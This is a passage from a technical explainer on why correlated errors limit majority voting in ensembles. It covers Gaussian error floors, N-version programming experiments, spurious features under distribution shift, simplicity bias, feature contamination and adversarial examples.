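Difficulty usually varies by degree, so many researchers replace the two kinds of input with a continuous scale. In the one-factor Gaussian model, each voter i has a hidden score on each input:

z_i = √λ W + √(1 − λ) ε_i

W is the same for every voter and represents the input's difficulty, while ε_i is specific to voter i. W and the ε_i are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Φ(t) is the probability that such a draw is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Voter i is right when z_i ≤ Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability p. The latent correlation λ is the correlation between two voters' hidden scores.

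Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use this model to work out what a very large majority can achieve. On any given input, half the values of ε_i are below zero, so the middle voter's score is √λ W. The majority is right when this score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), and wrong when W is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√λ. The error floor is the probability of the second case:

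error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√λ)

At a competence of 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 0.84. Dividing by the square root of a latent correlation of 0.5 gives 1.19, and a standard normal draw exceeds 1.19 about 12% of the time. A single voter is wrong 20% of the time, so even an unlimited number of voters removes only about two fifths of the errors. The floor for other values is:

| Competence | Single voter's error | Floor at λ = 0.1 | Floor at λ = 0.5 | Floor at λ = 0.9 |
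|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 21% | 36% | 39% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.4% | 12% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 5% | Below 0.001% | 1% | 4% |

At the same latent correlation, voting removes a larger fraction of the errors when the voters are more accurate. With λ = 0.5, it removes four fifths of the errors at a competence of 0.95 but only a tenth at 0.6.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that the floor applies even to the best possible rule for combining votes, if all voters have the same competence and latent correlation. Lowering the floor requires better voters, less correlated voters, or information other than their votes.

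The floor is above zero for every positive latent correlation because W is normally distributed and so has no upper limit. However competent the voters are, W is large enough on some inputs to push their competence below one half. The lack of an upper limit is an assumption about extreme inputs, which are rare in ordinary test data, so it is hard to check.

### Latent correlation and error correlation

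Researchers often write ρ for both the latent correlation and the error correlation, but the two numbers differ. A right-or-wrong record omits how far a voter's score was from the cutoff, so two voters' records are less correlated than their hidden scores. A latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.33 at a competence of 0.5, 0.29 at 0.8 and 0.20 at 0.95. Because the difference depends on competence, no single factor converts one into the other.

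Confusing the latent correlation with the error correlation can cause large errors. At a competence of 0.8 and a latent correlation of 0.5, the error correlation is 0.29 and the error floor is 12%. Using the error correlation in the formula for the floor gives 6% instead. Using the latent correlation in the formula for the effective number of votes gives a ceiling of 2, when the correct ceiling is about 3.4.

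Li and Hai applied the model to 28 language models and estimated latent correlations from the votes by tetrachoric inversion. This method finds the latent correlation that would make two voters agree as often as they do. It fails when a voter gives the same answer to almost every question, because the votes then contain too little information about the hidden score.

Even the correct error correlation leaves much open. Consider three very large groups, all with a competence of 0.6 and an error correlation of 0.1:

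- In one group, all voters copy a single source on a random 10% of inputs and vote independently on the rest. The majority is right 96% of the time.
- Another group follows the Gaussian model. Its latent correlation is about 0.16, and the majority is right about 74% of the time.
- In the third group, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability 0.32. The majority is right 60% of the time.

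The effective number of votes is 10 in all three groups. The Gaussian group is about as accurate as nine to eleven independent voters, but the accuracy of the other two is far from that.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers had to deal with correlated votes long before anyone polled language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes.

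*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that programs may not fail independently even if a project picks its programmers at random and they never communicate. Their failures are independent only if the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail is the same for every input. Otherwise the failures are correlated, just as votes are when some inputs are easy and others hard.

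Their numerical examples show how much a small correlation can reduce the gain from voting. In one, a program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs, and no more than 10% of programmers get any given input wrong. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. Because the inputs vary in difficulty, it takes 17, even though the error correlation comes to only about 0.03. In another example, more than half of the programmers get a few inputs wrong, so no number of versions can bring the failure rate below 5 in a million. In a third, reliability peaks at seven versions and falls as more are added.

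Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Suppose programs written with method A fail on 3% of numerical inputs and 1% of the others, programs written with method B do the reverse, and the two kinds of input are equally common. Each program then fails on 2% of inputs overall, and two programs would fail together on 0.04% if their failures were independent. Two programs written with method A fail together on 0.05%, but one program of each kind fails together on only 0.03%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the result depends on the covariance between how difficult inputs are for one method and how difficult they are for the other. If the covariance is negative, joint failures are rarer than under independence.

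In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

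Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

In the published counts, a program picked at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If three programs are picked at random, at least two of them fail together on about 37 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, that number would be about 1. A majority vote of three would therefore have failed about one-nineteenth as often as a single program, but about 34 times as often as independence would predict. A majority vote of all 27 programs would never have failed in the test, because no more than eight programs failed on any one input.

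About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change the result when two angles are nearly equal. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made different programs fail at different rates, but whenever one failed, another did too. Every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university does not explain them.

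The experiment used a single task, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson stressed that N-version programming was still useful, though less reliable than calculations that assumed independence had suggested. Some supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method has recently attracted new interest because language models make it cheap to produce many versions of a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

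### Can competence and independence both hold?

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that Condorcet's theorem cannot be applied as it stands, because its two main premises are plausible under different readings of "the probability that a voter is right".

If the probability that a voter is right is taken over many questions, it is reasonable to think it is above one half, but the votes are then correlated because some questions mislead everyone. If it is taken over one question, with all the evidence and circumstances fixed, it is more reasonable to think that the remaining errors are independent, but the probability may well be below one half because the question may be one of the misleading ones. In the easy-and-hard example, the average voter is right more than half the time over all inputs, and the votes are independent on each input,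 but neither way of defining the probability satisfies both conditions.

Their own solution weakens the premise about competence. They assume that questions on which competence is some distance above one half are at least as common as questions on which it is the same distance below. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3. Together with independence on each question, this implies that larger groups are at least as accurate as smaller ones. But their error need not tend to zero, because a large group still gets the misleading questions wrong.

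Eckhardt and Lee had already used essentially the same condition in 1985 to show that several versions of a program are on average at least as reliable as one. The earlier example with competences of 0.8 and 0.4 violates it, because no inputs have a competence of 0.6 to balance those at 0.4. This is why its accuracy could peak at nine voters and then decline. If the hard inputs had a competence of 0.2 and made up less than half of all inputs, a larger group would always be better, although its error would still approach the share of hard inputs.

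Another reply is that the theorem does not need complete independence. The opinion-leader example shows that a large group can tolerate some copying. Pivato proved that a large group's error can still tend to zero if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. The average covariance could shrink in this way if new voters kept bringing new sources of information, but it would stay above zero if all the voters relied on the same few sources.

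For a jury, these premises are mostly a matter of judgement, because nobody can put the same case to thousands of jurors and then look up the right answer. With classifiers, researchers can count how many voters are right on each labelled input, and then count the inputs that most voters get wrong. That second count holds only for similar data, and a distribution shift can change it.

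## How does a change in the data make different heuristics fail on the same inputs?

A vote can stay accurate after a distribution shift if the heuristics fail on different inputs or vote for different wrong answers. Whether they do depends on the shift, which may change one feature or many at once, and on training, which determines how much weight each feature gets. Lin and colleagues, who devised the cow, camel and dog example, also built a mathematical model that gives the exact accuracy of a vote after a shift, and changing one assumption in it makes a vote that was almost always right usually wrong.

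### A model of broken links

The model has three classes, and each feature has three possible values. In training, each value goes with one class, as grass goes with cows. This link always holds for an invariant feature. After the shift, a spurious feature keeps its link to a class with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, it takes one of its three values at random for that class.

The random value matches the original a third of the time, so after the shift a spurious feature supports the right answer with probability 1 − 2p/3 and each wrong answer with probability p/3. At p = 0 nothing changes, and at p = 1 the feature carries no information about the class. At p = 0.9, it supports the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 30% of the time.

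The links break independently of one another. The dogs' background may change from floor to grass, for example, while their fur stays black.

A break affects a whole class. If the dogs' background changes to grass, every dog stands on grass, so a classifier tends to get almost all of them right or almost all wrong. The accuracies below are averages over many possible shifts, whereas earlier theories mostly judged a classifier by its accuracy after the worst possible shift. By that standard, relying on spurious features looks bad whether a model works alone or in an ensemble.

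Every feature predicts the training labels perfectly, so they all have the same weight and each score is a count of votes. The inputs also contain a little random noise, which is too weak to overturn a lead but breaks ties, correctly half the time.

### One model and two

In the simplest example, a model uses two invariant features and three spurious ones. Suppose it receives a photograph of a dog. The two invariant features vote for dog, so the result depends on the other three:

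- If all three vote for cow, cow wins by three votes to two. This has probability (p/3)³, or p³/27. The same can happen with camel, so the total probability of an outright loss is 2p³/27.
- If two vote for cow and one for camel, dog and cow tie at two votes each. There are three ways to choose the odd one out and two ways to choose the leading rival, so the total probability of a tie is 6p³/27.
- In all other cases at least one spurious feature votes for dog, which then has at least three votes against at most two.

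Subtracting the losses and half of the ties gives an accuracy of 1 − 5p³/27, which is 86.5% at p = 0.9.

The proposition in the paper's main text has a different formula, 1 − p³/9, which would give 91.9%. The proof in the appendix gives 1 − 5p³/27, and the simulations there gave 86.6%, so the appendix is correct. Subtracting half of the ties but leaving out the outright losses produces the main-text formula.

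If we add a second model that uses two other invariant features and three other spurious ones, averaging the two models' scores produces one vote among four invariant and six spurious features. Cow wins outright only if all six spurious features vote for it, or if five do and the sixth votes for camel. The probability that either rival wins outright is 14p⁶/729. Dog and cow tie if five spurious features vote for cow and one for dog, or if four vote for cow and two for camel. The probability that dog ties with either rival is 4p⁵/81 + 2p⁶/243.

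Subtracting the losses and half of the ties gives an accuracy of 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729, which matches the paper's formula for the pair and equals 97.3% at p = 0.9. The pair makes a fifth as many errors as one model, even though each spurious feature is right only 40% of the time. Outvoting the invariant features takes at least five spurious features in the pair, while three can be enough in one model.

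Lin and colleagues conclude that models can perform better under a shift by using many different spurious features. The usual advice is instead to find the invariant features and discard the rest.

### When one event breaks every link

The formulas assume that the links break independently. Suppose instead that a single event, with probability p, gives all the spurious features of a class the same new direction, so that they all support one class chosen at random. That class is wrong two thirds of the time, and when it is wrong, the single model loses by three votes to two and the pair loses by six votes to four. Both are therefore right with probability 1 − 2p/3, which is 40% at p = 0.9.

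There is also a case in between. One event may break all the links at once but leave each feature to take its own random value. Given the event, the calculation is the same as before with p = 1, where the error is 5/27 for the single model and 35/729 for the pair. Multiplying by the probability of the event gives the middle row of this table:

| What happens to the spurious features, at p = 0.9 | One model | Two models averaged |
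|---|---|---|
| Links break independently | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| Links break together, and values are independent | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| Links break together, and all support the same class | 40% | 40% |

Each spurious feature is right 40% of the time in all three rows, so the differences between rows come entirely from the dependence between features. Failing at the same time does little harm by itself, but the vote collapses when the features also support the same wrong answer.

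The ratio of signal to noise explains why the second model stops helping. For larger numbers of features, Lin and colleagues show that accuracy rises with

((1 − p)n_s + n_v) / √n_s

where n_v is the number of invariant features and n_s the number of spurious ones. The numerator is the average lead of the right answer over a rival, and the denominator is proportional to the typical fluctuation of that lead. Doubling both kinds of feature multiplies the ratio by √2. If one event moves all the spurious features in the same direction, however, the fluctuation grows in proportion to n_s instead of its square root. Doubling then leaves the ratio unchanged, and so would adding a hundred more models of the same kind.

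Real shifts may be a mixture. Suppose the links break independently in 90% of shifts, and a common event moves them all in the same direction in the other 10%. At p = 0.9, a single model is right about 82% of the time and the pair about 92%. As more models with separate features are added to the vote, accuracy approaches 94%. The remaining 6% is an error floor that comes entirely from the common events.

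Adding more voters cannot lower this floor, but changing the balance between invariant and spurious features can. A model with three invariant features and two spurious ones is correct in all three rows of the table, because the two spurious features cannot outvote the other three. The advice to concentrate on invariant features is therefore sound when spurious features fail together, and diversity among spurious features is a good substitute only when they fail separately.

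### Features with a common cause

Several spurious features often share one cause. For example, suppose a hospital reserves its portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. The machine's images may be darker, come from a different angle and have a different marker in the corner. A classifier trained there could learn three rules, each linking one of these properties to severe illness. If a second hospital uses portable machines for everyone, all three rules will wrongly predict severe illness in its healthy patients.

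A habitat works the same way. Moving a cow to a desert changes the colour and texture of the ground and perhaps the light, and each of these is evidence for the label "camel". Moving it to snow changes just as many features, but no animal in the training data is associated with snow, so the wrong votes are less likely to agree. The desert case is closer to the bottom row of the table, and the snow case is closer to the middle row.

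In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) simulated a camera glitch by adding a line to one colour channel of every training image, whatever its label, and making the line brighter in the test images. A ResNet, a common type of image classifier, lost at least 27 percentage points of accuracy. The line did not predict the label in training, so a learned rule such as "line means truck" cannot explain the loss. They attribute it to the line mixing with the rest of the image in a way that a classifier cannot easily separate.

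In other cases only one feature changes, but many heuristics respond to it. TaxiGPT's rules for choosing moves failed together because they all used the same estimate of the taxi's position. The same can happen across models. If the two models in the example share one invariant and one spurious feature, their average is right 94.6% of the time at p = 0.9, compared with 97.3% when they share none. The shared spurious feature counts twice in the average, so a wrong answer can score highest with that feature and only three others. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues where all the coloured patches in an image changed together, averaging networks brought no gain.

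### The preference for simple features

Training often concentrates weight on a few of the features that predict the label, though spreading it over all of them might avoid some of these problems. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features and neglect complex ones, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their example of telling white swans from bears, colour is a simple feature that works for almost every bear except polar bears, while shape is more complex but works for nearly all bears.

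Here, a feature is simpler if a decision boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces, or cuts, to classify the data as well as possible. In one dataset, a single cut on the simplest feature separated the positive examples from the negative ones. For the complex features, the two classes alternated in five bands along a line, so a boundary needed four cuts. Each feature predicted the label perfectly by itself.

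The researchers then shuffled a feature's values between examples, so that it no longer related to the label, and measured the effect on trained networks. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the complex features at once barely changed their accuracy or the scores behind their predictions. This was true even of a dataset with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature before training.

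They found the same pattern in digit-and-vehicle images like those of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, except that the digit always matched the vehicle. Four standard image classifiers relied on the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature could classify only 95% of the examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. The networks still relied on the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy on test data.

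Each neglected feature could have supported a heuristic that stayed right when the simple feature failed. Simplicity bias gives those heuristics no weight, so a network can have hundreds of useful features available and in effect use only one heuristic. Training a second network does not necessarily add another to the vote. Three different kinds of network relied on the same simple feature in these experiments, and Shah and colleagues report that ordinary ensembles did not use the complex features either.

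The result is this extreme partly because the researchers built the datasets with features that differ greatly in simplicity. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data, where features are easier to define. They set out to define and establish the bias more rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. When many features are equally simple, networks can learn to rely on more of them. Lin and colleagues trained networks on images with 32 separate colour patches. Each network used several patches, and different networks used different ones.

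Simplicity bias causes errors after a shift only if the simple features are the ones that stop predicting the label. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features tend to be simple. Grass, for example, is probably easier to detect than the shape of a cow, but an invariant feature can also be simple.

### Why training uses spurious features even in easy tasks

Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether networks would still use spurious features if they had no obvious need for them. They defined a class of easy tasks in which the invariant features predict the label perfectly and a simple boundary separates the classes. The spurious feature has only two values, such as grass and sand, and predicts the label less reliably. Classifiers trained on these tasks still gave weight to the spurious feature, for two reasons.

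One reason a linear classifier uses the background, even when shape alone could separate the training examples, is that training for long enough tends toward the smallest weights that separate them all by a fixed margin. In experiments on images, separating more examples took larger weights. Suppose that 95% of the cows and camels are in their usual habitat and 5% are in the other animal's. If the classifier uses only shape, the shape weights must be large enough to separate all the animals. If it also uses the background, which helps with the 95%, the shape weights only have to be large enough for the other 5%. The second solution needs smaller weights overall, so training tends toward it.

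The size of the effect depends on r, the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the two backgrounds have values of +1 and −1, the weight on the background is at least 1 − 2√r. With r = 1/25, this weight is at least 0.6, so replacing grass with sand lowers a cow's margin by at least 1.2. That is enough to misclassify any cow whose margin was 1. As the minority shrinks, r falls and the classifier relies more on the background.

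The other reason is statistical and comes from the early steps of training. At first the classifier is about equally wrong on every example, so each one changes the weights by about the same amount. If 90% of the animals are in their usual habitat, they push the background weight up and the other 10% push it down, for a net push of 0.8. A feature that was always right would get a push of 1. As the errors shrink, so do the pushes, and further training corrects the early mistake very slowly. The spurious part of the score shrinks relative to the invariant part roughly in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that ratio can therefore take a million units of training time instead of a thousand.

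To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a dataset in which the spurious feature had no relation to the label. They then duplicated the examples in which it matched the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the larger set relied more on the spurious feature. The theory, which is about linear classifiers, also shows that on these easy tasks they stop relying on the spurious feature if neither kind of imbalance is present.

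Both effects depend on the training data rather than on a network's random starting weights, so separate networks trained on the same data are likely to acquire the same weakness. The effects also don't depend on why a feature matches the label. If the colour, the texture and the light all come from the habitat, training can give weight to all three, even though one change of habitat will reverse them together.

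### Feature contamination

A heuristic can also fail because of a feature that never predicted the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that this can happen in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from other animals in photographs, and one of its neurons supports "cow". A background feature, such as a warm tint, is equally common in photographs with and without cows. During training, photographs of cows increase the neuron's weight on whatever they contain, including the tint. Photographs of other animals should reduce the weight on the tint by the same amount, cancelling the increase.

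In a linear network they cancel. But a photograph doesn't change a ReLU neuron's weights if the neuron outputs zero on it. As training goes on, the neuron responds to almost all the cows and almost none of the other animals, so only the cows affect its weights. It ends up responding to a mixture of shape and tint.

This does no harm while the tint stays the same. Suppose the neuron adds 1 for a cow's shape and 0.8 for the warm tint, for an output of 1.8. If a new camera gives images a cold tint that contributes −0.8, the output falls to 0.2. If the tint contributes −1.2, the sum is negative and the output is zero, so the neuron no longer responds to the cow's shape. The same tint affects every neuron that has learned it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a substantial fraction of the neurons learn it, and that the network can have almost no error on familiar data and a large error after the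 shift.

In this case, the heuristics that support the right answer stop contributing together, and the margin shrinks until something else decides the result. This can happen without any heuristic supporting the wrong answer.

The proof also depends on all the background features changing together, from positive in training to negative after the shift. Each neuron gives little weight to any one feature, and the damage comes from their sum. If the features changed independently in random directions, most of their effects on a neuron would cancel.

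Evidence from larger networks is less direct. The researchers trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP and other pre-trained image models that perform well under distribution shift. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Spurious features in the originals' representations cannot easily explain the shortfall, because they should affect the originals and the copies alike.

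Neurons in the copies were also more selective for particular classes than neurons in untrained networks, and became less selective on shifted images. Feature contamination predicts both findings, but they do not show how much of the lost accuracy it caused. In another test, the researchers added red pixels around training images regardless of their labels, and visualisations of the features a ResNet had learned showed clear changes in colour.

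### Attraction, adoption and failure

A network can give weight to a spurious feature without failing because of it. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) distinguishes three things that can look alike: training gives a shortcut some weight, the shortcut takes over the classifier's decisions, and the classifier does badly on new data.

The model has one invariant feature and one spurious feature, the shortcut. Both features and the label are either +1 or −1. The correlation between the shortcut and the label is ρ, so the shortcut matches the label with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the two features. Training minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty on large weights. The logistic loss decreases as the margin grows, even when the answer is already right.

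Suppose first that the invariant feature is always right. If the shortcut correlates positively with the label in training, it raises the margin more often than it lowers it, so it gets a positive weight (attraction). But as long as the correlation is below 1, the invariant feature gets a larger weight and always decides the answer. The classifier therefore makes no errors on any new dataset, even one where the shortcut is always wrong, although its margins there are smaller.

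A classifier adopts the shortcut only if the invariant feature's correlation with the label, γ, is imperfect. If the shortcut's average correlation with the label in training is greater than γ, the classifier puts more weight on the shortcut and gives the same answers as the shortcut alone.

Whether this leads to failure depends on the new data. In Li's example, γ is 0.55 and the shortcut's correlation in training is 0.8, so the invariant feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. On a new dataset where the shortcut's correlation is 0.7, the classifier is right 85% of the time, which is better than the invariant feature. On another, where the correlation is −0.3, it is right only 35% of the time. In general, the shortcut does worse than the invariant feature if its correlation in the new data is below γ, and worse than chance if it is below zero.

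Evidence that a network uses a shortcut is therefore not enough to predict how it will do on new data. A developer also needs to know whether the shortcut decides the answers and how well it will work where the network is used.

Li's model has only two features, and the one with the larger weight always determines the prediction, so the model cannot show what happens when several shortcuts combine. Suppose the invariant feature has a weight of 1 and three shortcuts have weights of 0.4 each. The margin is 2.2 when all three shortcuts are right, 1.4 when one is wrong, and 0.6 when two are wrong, so the classifier still gives the right answer. When all three are wrong, the margin is −0.2. A developer who tested the classifier with each shortcut reversed, and then with each pair reversed, would find no errors, but the classifier would be wrong every time in a new hospital or habitat that reversed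 all three.

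## What do adversarial examples show about heuristics failing together?

An adversary can search for the combination of changes that defeats a classifier, which a developer can overlook. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. For instance, a photograph of a dog may look the same to us after the change, but the classifier now labels it a cat.

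In the vote model, an adversarial example is a distribution shift chosen to push many weak votes toward the same wrong answer. Each vote changes very little, but the changes add up instead of cancelling. Researchers can compare the adversarial change to the input with a random change of the same size, which is rarely possible when the shift comes from a new hospital or habitat.

### Many small changes in one direction

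Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a plain weighted sum is enough to produce adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had attributed them to extreme nonlinearity or overfitting.

Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an adversary changes each input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, so the score typically moves by only 0.01. The deliberate effect grows faster than the random one as the number of inputs rises, just as signal grows faster than noise as the number of voters rises.

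Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fit this argument. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% was wrong on 99% of the altered images. Training a network on images with random noise gave it almost no protection. Its error rate on adversarial examples was 86% or 90%, depending on the noise, compared with 89% for a network trained normally. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, cut the error rate to 18%.

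The strict form of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is wrong. Many networks behave like a patchwork of linear functions, each applying in its own region of the input space. The argument depends on an image and its adversarial version lying in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The vote model depends only on the weaker claim that many small effects can add up, even if none of them stays exactly proportional to the change in the input.

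### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which this can be calculated exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. Each of the d weak features equals ηy plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent across features.

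Suppose η is 3/√d. With d = 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so each feature's mean is shifted toward the right answer by only 3% of the standard deviation of its noise. The sign of a single weak feature is right 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the shift at 0.03 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01. The shift is then three standard deviations, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

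Now let an adversary shift every weak feature by 2η, or 0.06, against the label. Each feature then leans toward the wrong answer by 0.03, and the sign of the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. A single feature's competence has fallen only from 51.2% to 48.8%. Adding more features makes the required change to each one even smaller:

| Weak features | One feature's competence before the shift | Change to each feature | Average right before the shift | Average right after the shift |
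|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8% | 0.6 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 51.2% | 0.06 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.1% | 0.006 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If the adversary instead shifted each of the 10,000 features by 0.06 in a random direction, the average would typically move by 0.0006, and its accuracy would still round to 99.9%.

### The cost of accuracy

A classifier could avoid the attack by ignoring the weak features and using only the strong one. A small change cannot turn +1 into −1, so this classifier is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary. A classifier has to use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy on ordinary data.

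Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this task faces the same trade-off. If its error rate on ordinary data is at most δ, its accuracy against an adversary who can change each feature by 2η is at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy is right at most 76% of the time.

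The attack makes common inputs look like rare ones. In ordinary data, the strong feature points to the wrong label in 5% of examples, while the weak features point to the right one. After the attack, the strong feature is still right in 95% of examples, but the weak features now point to the wrong label. The classifier cannot distinguish these examples from the rare ordinary ones, because in both the strong and weak features disagree in the same way. If it errs on only 1% of ordinary examples, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the rare cases. Under attack, it therefore follows the strong feature when that feature is right in at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all examples.

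The result depends on several assumptions:

- The strong feature is imperfect. At p = 1, a classifier could use it alone and never be wrong.
- The weak features have the same noise for both labels, and this noise is unrelated to the strong feature. Otherwise a classifier might recognise the altered inputs. The weak features do not have to be independent of one another for the theorem to hold, though their independence is what makes their average so accurate.
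- The adversary may change every weak feature at once, and only the largest change to any one feature counts toward the limit. If we measured the whole change as a distance, it would be 6 for any number of features, which is the full distance between the two classes' averages. The change is tiny for each feature but not for the input as a whole.

Relaxing the last assumption weakens the trade-off. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proves this for an adversary who has to leave some properties unchanged, such as the octagonal shape that a proper stop sign must have. If the adversary could not change half of the weak features in the example, a classifier that averaged only that half would be right 98.3% of the time, with or without an attack.

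Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, when the weak features in their model are slightly stronger, a standard training method produces a linear classifier that is right more than 99% of the time on ordinary data and less than 1% of the time under attack. Adversarial training instead produces one that relies on the strong feature. Any other classifier trained normally on the same kind of data would also use the weak features, so a shift that defeats one would defeat the rest. When an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, this is called transfer.

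### Non-robust features in real images

How much the theorem matters for real classifiers depends on whether real images have such weak features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that they do. The paper defines a feature as any function f(x) that turns an input into a number, and calls it useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but a tiny change to the input can reverse its prediction. Every weak feature in the previous model is non-robust.

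To test whether networks learn such features from photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong. They very slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it as that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labeled "frog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

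With the new classes picked at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figure was 87.9%. A dog's visible shape had almost no relation to the new labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

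They also ran a harder version in which each class had a fixed replacement label, so every dog was labeled "frog", for example. A network that learned from visible shapes would label real dogs as frogs and fail the test. The new network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the two experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

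To study transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-replacement images and compared how well each kind learned with how often the original network's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of that kind. The kinds that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often. We would expect this if transfer comes from shared non-robust features, though five kinds of network are a small sample for establishing a trend.

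### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Not every adversarial example works this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. Only 0.8% of them transferred to new networks, compared with 52.1% of ordinary adversarial examples.

Nakkiran repeated the fixed-replacement experiment with these images, and the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The alterations contained nothing useful to learn, so the network learned to match each visible shape with the wrong label.

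In another of Nakkiran's experiments, a network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, which requires no fragile patterns. A tenth of the training labels were wrong, and the network that memorised them became so sensitive that a change of 0.01 to each pixel reversed almost all its answers. A simple linear classifier could have withstood a change of 0.9.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from non-robust features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

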